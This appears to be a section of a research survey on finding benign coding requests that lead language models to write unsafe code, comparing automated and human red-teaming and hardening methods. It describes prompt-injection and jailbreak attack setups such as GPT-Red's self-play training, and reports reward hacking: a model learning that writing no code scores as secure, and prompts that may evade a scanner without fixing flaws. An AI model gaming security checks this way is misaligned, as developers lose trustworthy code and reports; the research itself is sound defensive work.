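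The methods that change the task also produce the most realistic prompts. Three experienced Python programmers rated the quality of 30 RiskyPy tasks at 8.8 out of 10 on average. Realism also matters for attacks. The Purdue team re-implemented 17 published attacks and found that recent defences stopped them easily, mostly because the attacks relied on contrived settings such as fiction. However, none of these researchers measured how often users send similar requests.

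### Cost, and what the results say about failure rates

The published costs are hard to compare because the methods produce different things. Finding a comment for one weakness in GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost at most $5.80 with INSEC. RiskyPy's cost of $0.05 per task is similar to SecureForge's, which is about $0.02 to $0.09 per prompt, depending on which of its cost figures is right. With 100 candidates over 150 rounds, DeceptPrompt may have to score up to 15,000 texts for one task. Scoring a text against a fixed program takes less compute than generating a new program, but SecureForge's chains generate only 210 to 490 programs per seed.

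None of the searches measures P(F), the overall rate of unsafe code in ordinary use. An optimiser gives a lower limit on the worst case, because another search might find something worse. REDCODER and COMET measure success on chosen tasks against a particular opponent. Einstein and colleagues define their target as the chance of any finding when a prompt exercises a given weakness, so it leaves out how often such prompts occur.

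Two of the methods could supply part of what an estimate needs. Before any filtering, CodeLMSec's prompts are samples from a known model, so with an open model such as CodeGen, researchers could calculate each prompt's probability. That is one of the two probabilities needed for an importance sampling weight, but the other depends on users and would still be missing.

ASTRA's categories could be the types of request in an estimate that adds up failure rates by type, but the rates would still have to come from random samples.

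There is no shared benchmark for ranking these methods. Mo and colleagues compared theirs with general jailbreak methods but not with INSEC or DeceptPrompt, and the other studies used different models, tasks and detectors. They also defined success differently, as getting one flagged program in a single attempt, in five attempts or in a whole conversation. A fair test would give each method the same target model and the same number of rollouts, then generate new programs from the prompts it found and check them with a detector that none of the searches had used. Attacks and benign prompts would still need separate rankings, because the success rate of a hidden comment doesn't measure how often a model writes unsafe code when a developer makes an ordinary request, such as for a login page.

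## Automated and manual red-teaming compared

People and programs have both found ordinary coding requests that lead to unsafe code, but apparently no published experiment has compared them on the same model with the same budget. The direct comparisons cover other failures, such as revealing a secret or following instructions hidden in a web page, and their results conflict on whether people or programs do better.

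### 89 scenarios and 80,000 prompts

Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 scenarios by hand in 2021, while Einstein and colleagues report 80,000 generated prompts in 2026. The roughly 8,000 prompts for each model are still 90 times the number of hand-written scenarios. The number of common software weaknesses covered rose only from 18 to 25, so most of the additional prompts are further examples of the same kinds of flaw.

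The larger set's prompts are not necessarily better tests. The failure rates can't show which set is better, because the models, detectors and selection of prompts all differed. Running the 2021 scenarios on current models with SecureForge's detector would give a first comparison. Unlike the generated set, the hand-written set can also show the effects of individual changes to a prompt, because it includes 17 versions of a single task.

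Einstein and colleagues correctly argue that hand-written scenarios cannot cover all the benign prompts that might lead to unsafe code, but chains that stay close to 250 seeds cannot cover them either. SecureForge also depends on the earlier manual work, because it uses the 2021 scenarios as examples for the model that writes its seed prompts.

Researchers studying unsafe code have mostly compared automated red-teaming methods with each other, as Mo and colleagues did with REDCODER. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) likewise reports that its agent, which attacks coding assistants such as Cursor, has higher success rates than automated jailbreak methods.

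### 214,271 attempts on Crucible

The largest observational comparison comes from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts made by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In many challenges, the user has to make a model reveal text it has been instructed to keep secret. Users could type prompts into a chat window or send them from their own program.

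The success rates refer to user–challenge pairs, each of which covers everything one user tried on one challenge:

| Approach | Pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual attempts | 187 | 63.1% |

Crucible did not record whether a person or a program had written each prompt, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They first divided the attempts into sessions, starting a new session whenever a user paused for more than five minutes. They then classified the sessions in three stages:

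1. **Simple rules.** A session with more than 1,000 prompts, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated. A session with ten or fewer counted as manual.
2. **A trained classifier.** This used features such as the number of prompts, the regularity of their timing and the variety of internet addresses they came from.
3. **Language models.** Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o read the sessions that the classifier had marked as likely to be automated and made the final decision.

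The result was 868 automated sessions out of 19,823. A pair counted as automated if it included even one automated session.

These rules bias the comparison towards automation. A user who tried five prompts and lost interest counts as a manual failure. A determined user who returned many times had more sessions, and so more chances for one to count as automated. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably labels some manual sessions as automated.

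Users also chose whether to automate. Those who wrote a program were probably more skilled or more determined than the average user, and might have done better by hand as well. However, their higher success rate does not seem to come from choosing easier challenges. If manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges, at the success rates the paper gives for each, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly their actual rate. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of these comparisons are based on only one or two automated solutions.

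### How many attempts a solution took

Automated users also tried far more prompts. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But 868 sessions averaging 472.5 attempts would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. The figures are probably averages per user–challenge pair, since that would give the right total.

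On that reading, manual users needed about 17 attempts per solved challenge, and users with any automation needed about 680. The website counted a challenge as solved however many attempts it took, so success rates are higher for users who keep trying. One program made a model reveal the contents of a hidden database table on its 614th attempt. In another challenge, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a riddle. Few people would have continued through 613 failures, but a person might still be preferable when each attempt costs money.

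The figures for time are less reliable. Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual users were 5.2 times as fast, but the medians they give, 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 without, differ by a factor of 7.7. They also give a median of 22 minutes for all users who solved a challenge. An overall median cannot be higher than the medians of both groups, so they must have measured these times in different ways or made an error. The text also gives a manual solving time for one challenge that, according to the table, nobody solved manually.

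Even correct solution times would be weak evidence of which approach is faster. Mulla and colleagues point out that users have no reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so the quick solutions are mostly manual.

They recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out. The success rates do not directly support this advice, since users who only automated succeeded more often than those who also worked by hand. But the comparison is not evidence against the advice either, because the mixed group probably includes many users who turned to a program after failing by hand.

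### Two comparisons with opposite results

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) found that human testers succeeded in all 29 scenarios where they could be compared with an automated search, which succeeded in 69% of them.

Comparisons between automated and manual red-teaming call for caution for two reasons. People vary in skill, so the average participant in an open competition may do much worse than an expert. A program can also make hundreds of attempts in the time a person needs for a few, so comparing them by number of attempts favors the person, while comparing them by hours may favor the program.

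The 100% human success rate also combines many people's attempts. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, and up to about 500 people could try it, while the search had a single run. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Three runs of the search could have reached as much as 97% if their results were independent.

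Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The best individual and the search were therefore close, and the large gap comes from comparing many people's combined results with a single run of the search.

A year later, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. OpenAI's shorter account of the work, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people.

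GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. In each round, the attacker receives a goal and a place where it may insert text, such as a single search result. It tests drafts on a defender, then submits a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works and automatic checks confirm that the text follows the rules of the scenario. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

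When trained against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against many defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses. The whole process used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which few other organisations could afford.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the public competition that produced the human results. Participants attacked 13 models through a web page that showed results in real time, but the models' names were hidden. GPT-Red could test its drafts on the target model with a tool that can also return token probabilities and other models' assessments of the attack.

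OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts first. Attacker training improved results further. In a separate set of ten tasks, GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled.

The two studies also count human success differently:

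| | Nasr and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of people | 100% | 13% |
| Success rate of the program | 69% | 84% |
| What the human rate measures | Whether any participant succeeded | Probably the average success of human attacks |
| What the program could do | Make up to 800 attempts in one run | Test and revise drafts before submitting |

A crowd can succeed in every scenario even if most of its attacks fail, so the two human rates are consistent. The results for the programs suggest progress between 2025 and 2026, although the scenarios and targets differed. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

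### Strategies designed by people and by programs

One person or program can devise an attack strategy and another can send the prompts. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) separated these roles by running the same automated system with different sets of strategies. The system started with four strategies designed by people. An agent then added eight more by searching recent research papers, implementing promising ideas from them and combining others into new attacks.

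The test used 240 harmful requests that a model should refuse, with Llama-3.1-70B as the target:

| Strategies available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Designed by people | 75% |
| Proposed by the agent | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

The paper's text gives 86% for the combination, but two of its tables give 82%. The three-point difference between the human and machine strategies is about seven requests, which could easily be chance. The agent also had twice as many strategies, and it took several of them from papers written by people. The experiment therefore shows that a program can find and use published ideas without help, but not that it is as inventive as the researchers who came up with them.

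Zhou and colleagues also compared the variety of the system's prompts with that of a human-written benchmark. A plot of the prompts' meanings showed similar coverage, but it included only three of 43 risk categories. For benign coding requests, such a plot would show whether the tasks vary, but not whether they lead to different weaknesses in the code.

### How instructions shape an automated search

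Even programs that run without supervision start from instructions, which people usually write. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 manual red-teaming exercises and 190 automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some contained no explanation of what would count as harmful.

To measure the effect, they took five sets of instructions from real manual red-teaming exercises and had a language model rewrite them into 45 versions with different harms and levels of detail. An automated attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five open models, for 22,500 attacks. The attacker and its method of refining prompts stayed the same throughout.

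| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / as one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without a definition of the harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The level of detail is the best-tested feature because Feffer and colleagues varied it deliberately, but its effect is small and differed between types of harm. The effects of examples and definitions are larger but less certain. Some of the five original texts had them and others did not, so another difference between the texts could explain the results. The experiment had no human participants and tested physical, psychological and autonomy harms, not unsafe code.

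SecureForge's results may depend on its instructions too. If examples have a similar effect on coding requests, replacing the 2021 scenarios could change the tasks in the collection and the measured failure rate. Running the seed stage with several sets of examples would test this and take little compute. Without this test, a low failure rate for one type of weakness could mean that the model handles it well or that the instructions led to easy tasks.

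### Why jailbreak results may not apply to coding requests

The results from Zhou and colleagues and Feffer and colleagues concern jailbreaks. The comparison of GPT-Red with people and the 29 scenarios of Nasr and colleagues concern prompt injection. Crucible includes both kinds of attack. In each case, the attacker wants something the model or its developer is trying to prevent.

A developer who asks for a login page does not want a security flaw, and the model has no reason to refuse. A skill that helps with jailbreaks, such as inventing a persuasive excuse, therefore helps little in finding benign prompts that lead to unsafe code. The excuse could even make the prompt useless as a test, because ordinary developers would not write it.

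Mo and colleagues provide some direct evidence of the difference. They tried the four general attack methods on four coding models, and 14 of the 16 combinations produced vulnerable code less often than a direct request did, although even these tasks were not benign.

The same distinction limits a forecast about human testers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. Jailbreaks succeeded much less often once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers therefore predict that human testers will become less effective as models improve.

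No people took part in that experiment. The forecast treats a person as an attacker with a fixed test score of 89.8% and assumes that the attacker has to outwit the target. A benign prompt does not outwit anyone, so a person can still find one that leads a more capable model to write unsafe code. The more likely difficulty for people is that failures become rarer and take more attempts to find.

Self-play could in principle search for benign prompts too. The attacker would earn a reward when an ordinary request led to unsafe code, but not when the request asked for the flaw. If the reward came from a static analyser, though, the attacker would also learn to trigger its false alarms.

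### Finding new kinds of failure and checking results

Trying more prompts cannot reveal a weakness that the detector has no rule for. Human work is most useful for noticing such weaknesses and writing the rules or tests needed to detect them.

Experts can explain the failures that an automated test finds. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), they examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models. Kimi-K3 tended to implement only the defences that the specification spelled out. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes treated the test as too strict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often wrote validation that did not protect the program, and Claude Fable 5 tended to reproduce existing code along with its vulnerability.

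A count of analyser warnings would not have separated these causes, which call for different remedies. Twenty attempts per model are enough to notice a pattern but not to measure it well. If 12 of the 20 show the same behaviour, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A program could narrow that range by checking thousands of further attempts for the behaviour.

Automated methods, like people, can come up with new ideas. According to an earlier OpenAI article, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, these methods tended to repeat known attacks or produce new ones that did not work. Panfilov and colleagues also note that people had found some strategies that automated methods had not. GPT-Red has since found a class of attack that was new to its developers, in which planted text imitates the target model's own reasoning. For unsafe code, Pourleyli and colleagues used an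 agent that found types of weakness two static analysers had missed. Human testers are still the safer choice for finding unfamiliar failures, but their advantage is shrinking.

People are also needed to check results, because a search can exploit mistakes in its own scoring. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 against the human-written attacks from the competition, the automatic grader reported one success, but human inspection showed that it was a false positive.

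### Coverage and repeated measurement

Automated tools are better suited than people to trying many variations of a prompt and measuring how often each one leads to unsafe code. SecureForge's evaluation requires checking 2,500 programs per model. At two minutes per program, that would take a person about 83 hours, and the search generates at least 20 times as many programs. The work also has to be repeated for each new model.

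Consistency matters as much as speed. A program can send exactly the same prompts to each new model and apply the same rules to the answers. Two groups of people would write different prompts, and even the same group would probably change its approach after seeing the first results. However, developers may train their models on a fixed set of prompts, so a program also needs to generate new ones.

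Amazon combines the two approaches to test its Nova models, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025). Human evaluators first identify prompts that may lead to prohibited answers. A language model uses some of these as examples to write more. The system uses the prompts that succeed as examples for the next round and repeats the process across languages and types of input. Amazon applies the same system to false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request.

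For unsafe code, people could choose which weaknesses to look for, write some of the starting prompts and decide what counts as an ordinary request. Software could then generate variations of the prompts and run each one many times. Finally, reviewers could check a random sample of the flagged programs. With 200 programs, they could estimate the share of false alarms to within about seven percentage points, and at two minutes per program the review would take less than seven hours.

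## Using the failing prompts to make models write safer code

In SecureForge's last stage, a program uses the failing prompts to write a better system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every user request. Other researchers have used similar prompts to train the model itself or to improve the tools that check its code.

### How GEPA rewrites a system prompt

SecureForge uses a general method for improving prompts that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, developed for tasks such as mathematics and question answering. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of candidate system prompts and revises one at a time. In SecureForge, each round has five steps:

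1. **Pick** a system prompt from the pool.
2. **Test** it on three failing requests. The model under test writes a program for each, and Semgrep scores the program −1 if any rule matches and +1 if none does.
3. **Report** the results to GPT-5.4, including the programs, the weaknesses and their line numbers.
4. **Rewrite** the system prompt. GPT-5.4 looks for what the current version failed to prevent and writes a new one.
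5. **Compare** the two versions on the same three requests. If the new one scores higher, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the system prompt with the best average score on the larger set.

The line numbers make the feedback much more useful. A score of −1 for the mailing-list function shows only that something is wrong. If the feedback also includes the SQL injection flaw on line 12, GPT-5.4 can add an instruction to pass user input to the database as parameters. Einstein and colleagues also tried MIPRO, another popular prompt optimiser, and found that GEPA reduced unsafe code significantly more.

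GEPA keeps system prompts that score best on at least one request, even if another prompt has a better average. For example, if one prompt prevents most flaws but fails on login pages, and a weaker one handles login pages well, GEPA keeps both. It then chooses which prompt to revise at random, favouring those that are best on more requests. This preserves useful instructions that a search for the best average would discard.

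The formal objective is to find the system prompt I that minimises the total failure probability over the collection:

I* = argmin_I Σⱼ Σ_{x ∈ Pⱼ} p_fail(x; I)

Here Pⱼ is the set of failing prompts for weakness j, and p_fail(x; I) is the chance of unsafe code when the model receives request x with system prompt I. Every prompt counts equally, no matter how often users send such requests. The objective also does not measure whether the code works, so an empty program would earn the full score. *PurpCode* reports this problem: during training, a model learned that writing no code always counted as secure.

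Three requests are a very small test. If each fails half the time, a rewritten system prompt that changes nothing still has a 34% chance of scoring higher than the old one. Testing on the larger set has to filter out versions that won by luck. Einstein and colleagues write that GEPA tests each candidate on the entire collection, but they also used its "light" setting, which suggests a small budget. Testing ten candidates on the 8,000 prompts for one model would require generating 80,000 programs, about as many as the search itself.

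### Results on the held-out prompts

Einstein and colleagues tested the finished system prompts on the 250 held-out requests. Unsafe code fell by up to 48% in relative terms, depending on the model, while the share of programs that passed their tests stayed about the same or rose slightly.

The more demanding comparison is with a model that already has instructions to write secure code and information about the weaknesses under test. The paper shows these results only in graphs, but *Custom Prompts for Safer Code* gives numbers for programs that passed their tests:

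| Model | Told which weaknesses to avoid | SecureForge's system prompt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8% | 10.1% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 21.4% | 12.4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.1% | 15.6% | 29% |
| Average | 20.1% | 11.8% | 41% |

The averages probably cover only OpenAI's models, because the paper's graph of this comparison shows no others. The article, however, describes the averages as covering all the models tested.

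The baseline is weaker than it sounds because its main instruction is a request for production code and a warning that static analysis will check it for weaknesses, with hardly any advice on how to avoid them. GEPA's prompts contain detailed advice based on many specific findings. The comparison therefore shows that detailed advice works better than a general warning, but not that GEPA's advice is better than a security expert's guide or Semgrep's own rules pasted into the system prompt.

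The 48% may also include a selection effect. Einstein and colleagues say they measured the rate after hardening on "brand new scenarios". If the rate before hardening came from the same rollouts that qualified the prompts, it would be too high. In the earlier example, where most candidate prompts fail 1% of the time and the rest 32%, the failure rate would be 26% in the qualifying rollouts and 23% in new rollouts for the same prompts, even without hardening. The comparison in the table avoids this problem if both columns come from new rollouts.

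Hardening reduced every type of weakness except code injection (CWE-94), in which a program runs text from a user as code, and missing authentication (CWE-306). Einstein and colleagues suggest that GEPA may have adopted a strategy for passing the tests that makes code injection more likely. They also point out that authentication depends on the design of a whole application, which a single file may not capture. The second explanation is more convincing, since a model that writes one function often has no information about where users log in. But each weakness has only ten held-out prompts, so a few unusual tasks could also produce an exception.

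### Transfer to real coding tasks

Einstein and colleagues also tested the system prompts on the 203 tasks from SWE-chat, which GEPA had never used. The share of programs that both passed their tests and had no Semgrep findings rose by up to 13.5%, with the clearest gains in the strongest GPT models.

This is good evidence that the instructions help beyond the synthetic prompts. But the figure is the best result among ten models, and it measures security and function together. If a longer system prompt made a model follow the request more carefully, more programs would pass their tests and the joint rate would rise even if the code were no safer.

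The transfer also doesn't show that Markov chain Monte Carlo was necessary. Einstein and colleagues do not report a comparison between running GEPA on the 250 seed prompts and running it on the full collection. GEPA can often improve a prompt with only a few rollouts, according to Agrawal and colleagues, so the seeds might have been enough.

### Safer code or fewer Semgrep findings

Semgrep guides the hardening and also grades it. A fall in its findings can therefore have several causes. In the following made-up cases, the share of flagged programs falls from 20.5% to about 12% each time:

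| | Programs that are unsafe | Unsafe programs flagged | Safe programs flagged | All programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 15% | 80% | 10% | 20.5% |
| The model fixes real flaws | 3% | 80% | 10% | 12% |
| The model avoids false alarms | 15% | 80% | 0% | 12% |
| The model writes flaws that Semgrep misses | 15% | 23% | 10% | 12% |

The last case can happen without any intention to deceive. For example, a rule might match only strings joined inside the call to `execute`. If the system prompt says to keep such calls simple, the model may join the strings one line earlier, which leaves the SQL injection in place but stops the rule from matching.

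Testing on new tasks cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a habit of avoiding patterns that Semgrep flags will also work on SWE-chat. The real improvement could also be larger than measured, since general advice about checking input may prevent flaws that Semgrep has no rule for.

It would help to use a second analyser, for example by hardening with Semgrep and grading with CodeQL. CodeQL might catch the SQL injection above, but it misses some flaws too. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show a program that loads a login token with Python's `pickle` module, which lets an attacker run code by sending a crafted token. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the program, but CodeQL did not.

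Security tests that run the code would provide better evidence. Researchers could give a model the CWEval tasks with and without the optimised system prompt and count the programs that both work and resist the attack. If hardening fixes real flaws, the count should be higher with the prompt.

Reading the optimised system prompts would also help, because it would show whether they give advice about parameterised queries or just list function names to avoid. The SecureForge documentation from May 2026 includes neither a finished system prompt nor a command for the hardening stage.

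### Training on discovered prompts

A system prompt works with any model that accepts one, including those available only through an API. Researchers who have a model's weights can train on failing prompts instead. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *PROSEC*, did this in three steps:

1. **Write risky requests.** A language model lists situations in which a particular weakness tends to occur and combines them with ordinary coding requests. A request to find a character in a string might become one for a web page that also displays the string. The program groups similar requests and keeps one from each group.
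2. **Collect pairs of programs.** The model under training answers each request. If a static analyser flags the answer, the same model repairs it, and the analyser checks the result.
3. **Train on preferences.** The model learns to prefer the repaired program to the flagged one.

Training on these pairs alone can make a model add security code where it isn't needed. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs in which the request is ordinary and the preferred answer is the program without the extra security code.

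ProSec reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini and from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama-7B, without a significant loss of coding ability. Training on SafeCoder's data, which came from real security fixes, reduced those shares only to 45% and 40%. ProSec's requests came from a single round of writing and grouping, so a random walk isn't needed to produce useful training prompts.

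Phi-3-mini wrote vulnerable code 40.8% of the time before training and 25.0% after training on all of ProSec's data. Training on a random subset the size of SafeCoder's dataset, about a seventh of the total, achieved about three quarters of that reduction, lowering the rate to 28.9%. If the same is true of SecureForge's prompts, a few thousand might work nearly as well as the full collection. The `rollout` command in SecureForge's toolkit produces safe and unsafe programs for the same prompt, so researchers could test this with preference training too.

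*PurpCode* trains a model to reason about security before it writes code. The model first learns from worked examples that go through the relevant security rules. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass automatic checks. To stop the model from avoiding code altogether, the reward for a coding task is 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for insecure code. The training prompts include about 69,000 requests built from vulnerable programs, plus 16,000 attacks. Not all the prompts are benign, and some openly ask for an unsafe method.

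*PurpCode* also compares three training methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B:

| Test | How it checks the code | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Functional and security tests, plus CodeQL | 48% | 20% | 56% | 52% |

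*The first two rows give the share of secure code; the last also requires the code to work.*

CodeGuru supplied PurpCode's training reward, so the CodeLMSec result is a partly independent check. The large gain on CodeLMSec shows that the model learned more than how to satisfy CodeGuru. But CodeLMSec does not test whether the code works. The model trained with SafeCoder scored almost perfectly on CodeLMSec, while its CWEval score fell by more than half, much as CodeLlama-7B's had. The SafeCoder model also answered only 15% to 51% of the harmless requests in four tests for excessive refusal. PurpCode's model answered at least 97%, so refusals do not explain its CodeLMSec result.

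On CWEval, the gains from ProSec and PurpCode are too small to distinguish from chance. The scores are all multiples of 4%, which fits a set of 25 tasks, so PurpCode's improvement amounts to one more task and ProSec's to two. The training may still have helped, since a test with 25 tasks could easily miss a moderate improvement. But these scores show how different a result can look when the test runs the code, and SecureForge has not yet been tested this way.

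### Checking the code afterwards

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check what it writes. *BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses red-teaming results to improve the checker. The agent keeps a library of examples, including pairs of secure and insecure programs. When it receives new code, it finds the most similar examples, summarises them as rules and uses the rules to look for a flaw. If it suspects one, it writes a test and runs it in an isolated container before deciding whether the code is flawed.

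Running the code is necessary because the examples made the checker quicker to flag code as unsafe, which increased false positives. With the tests, BlueCodeAgent had 19.3% fewer false positives on average than the underlying models alone. But the agent runs a test only after it has flagged a possible flaw, so testing cannot recover a flaw that it missed. As a second detector for SecureForge, it would be most useful for checking which of Semgrep's findings are real.

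The simplest alternative is to scan each program and ask the model to try again if the scanner finds something. Xu and colleagues compared this with their training on Phi-3-mini:

| Method | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 40.8% |
| Up to 3 revisions | 31.4% |
| Up to 5 revisions | 26.3% |
| Up to 10 revisions | 19.4% |
| ProSec training, no revisions | 25.0% |

Training made code about as safe as five revisions did here, but a developer willing to wait for ten revisions would get safer code without training. Training takes more resources at the start, while revisions add a delay whenever the scanner finds a problem.

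Einstein and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the GPT models. After each finding, they gave the model the line number and asked for new code, up to about 36 times. With SecureForge's system prompt, a few retries left fewer flagged programs than 30 retries with any of the simpler instructions.

Surprisingly, 30 retries were not enough. If each retry had even a 20% chance of removing the finding, only about 0.1% of the flagged programs would remain after 30. In the remaining cases, the model must therefore hardly ever remove the finding, perhaps because the task requires the flagged code. SecureForge's system prompt might lead the model to use a safer design in such cases, or to leave out the required feature. The comparison can't distinguish these outcomes, because it counts programs whether or not they pass their tests.

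Retrying has the same weakness as GEPA, but to a greater degree, because it stops when the scanner reports no more problems. The two methods still work well together, since a hardened system prompt reduces the number of programs that need another attempt, and the scanner catches some of the unsafe programs that the prompt didn't prevent.

### Whether hardening survives rewording

A defence that depends on how developers phrase their requests will offer little protection in ordinary use. Tessa and colleagues tested SafeCoder, SVEN and *PromSec* (2024) on edited prompts, with edits that included beginner's questions and reversed security advice. SVEN places learned vectors before the prompt to steer the model towards secure code. *PromSec* uses a neural network to repair the language model's code, turns the repaired code into a better prompt, and repeats the process.

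The results depend heavily on how one checks the code:

| Method and check | Original prompts | Beginner's questions | Reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, static analyser | 94% | 85% | 81% |
| SafeCoder, static analyser | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| PromSec, static analyser | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| SVEN, tests | 5.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder, tests | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| PromSec, tests | 13.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

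*The analyser rows give the share of code rated secure on each method's own tasks. The test rows give the share that passed tests of both function and security on a shared set of tasks.*

Informal wording made SVEN and SafeCoder only modestly worse and PromSec better, according to the analysers. In the tests, however, 60% of PromSec's programs did not run properly even with the original prompts, and 76% did not with beginner's questions. Some of these failures were minor. In one case, PromSec produced a working script when the test expected a function with a particular name.

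The test scores are also low because the models are old. They include the small CodeGen and GPT-3.5. The scores are still more reliable than the combined rates of 3% to 17% that Tessa and colleagues report for reworded prompts. A combined rate should count only programs that pass every check, including the tests, so it cannot be higher than the rate for the tests alone, but all the reported combined rates are.

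The paper *Position*, presented at a 2026 symposium of the AI research association AAAI, uses this work to argue that published security scores overstate how well hardening works. In its own example, rewording lowers SafeCoder's score from 89.0% to 86.3%, which Tessa and colleagues describe as minor sensitivity, not severe brittleness. Their criticism of using the same static analyser to create training data and judge security is stronger, and it applies directly to SecureForge.

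Search-based hardening has not yet been shown to work on reworded prompts. SecureForge's held-out prompts describe new tasks, but a language model wrote them in much the same style as the prompts used for hardening, including the reminders about production quality. The SWE-chat tasks are closer to real users' wording, but combining each conversation into one request probably removed many of the fragments and ambiguities that make real prompts difficult.

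PurpCode faced a harder test in one respect, because university teams attacked it in Amazon's competition. On 1,000 conversations designed to defeat a smaller version of the model, 77.6% of the 32-billion-parameter version's answers were secure, compared with 57.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's. However, CodeGuru both supplied the training reward and judged these answers.

A direct test of SecureForge would keep each held-out task the same and change only the wording, for example to a beginner's question or a hurried one-line request. Prompts with reversed advice would be less informative, because they ask for the flaw. Two new wordings of all 250 prompts, with ten rollouts each with and without the hardened system prompt, would produce 10,000 programs per model. That is less than a fifth of what the search already generates, and would leave enough compute to run security tests on a sample of the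 programs.
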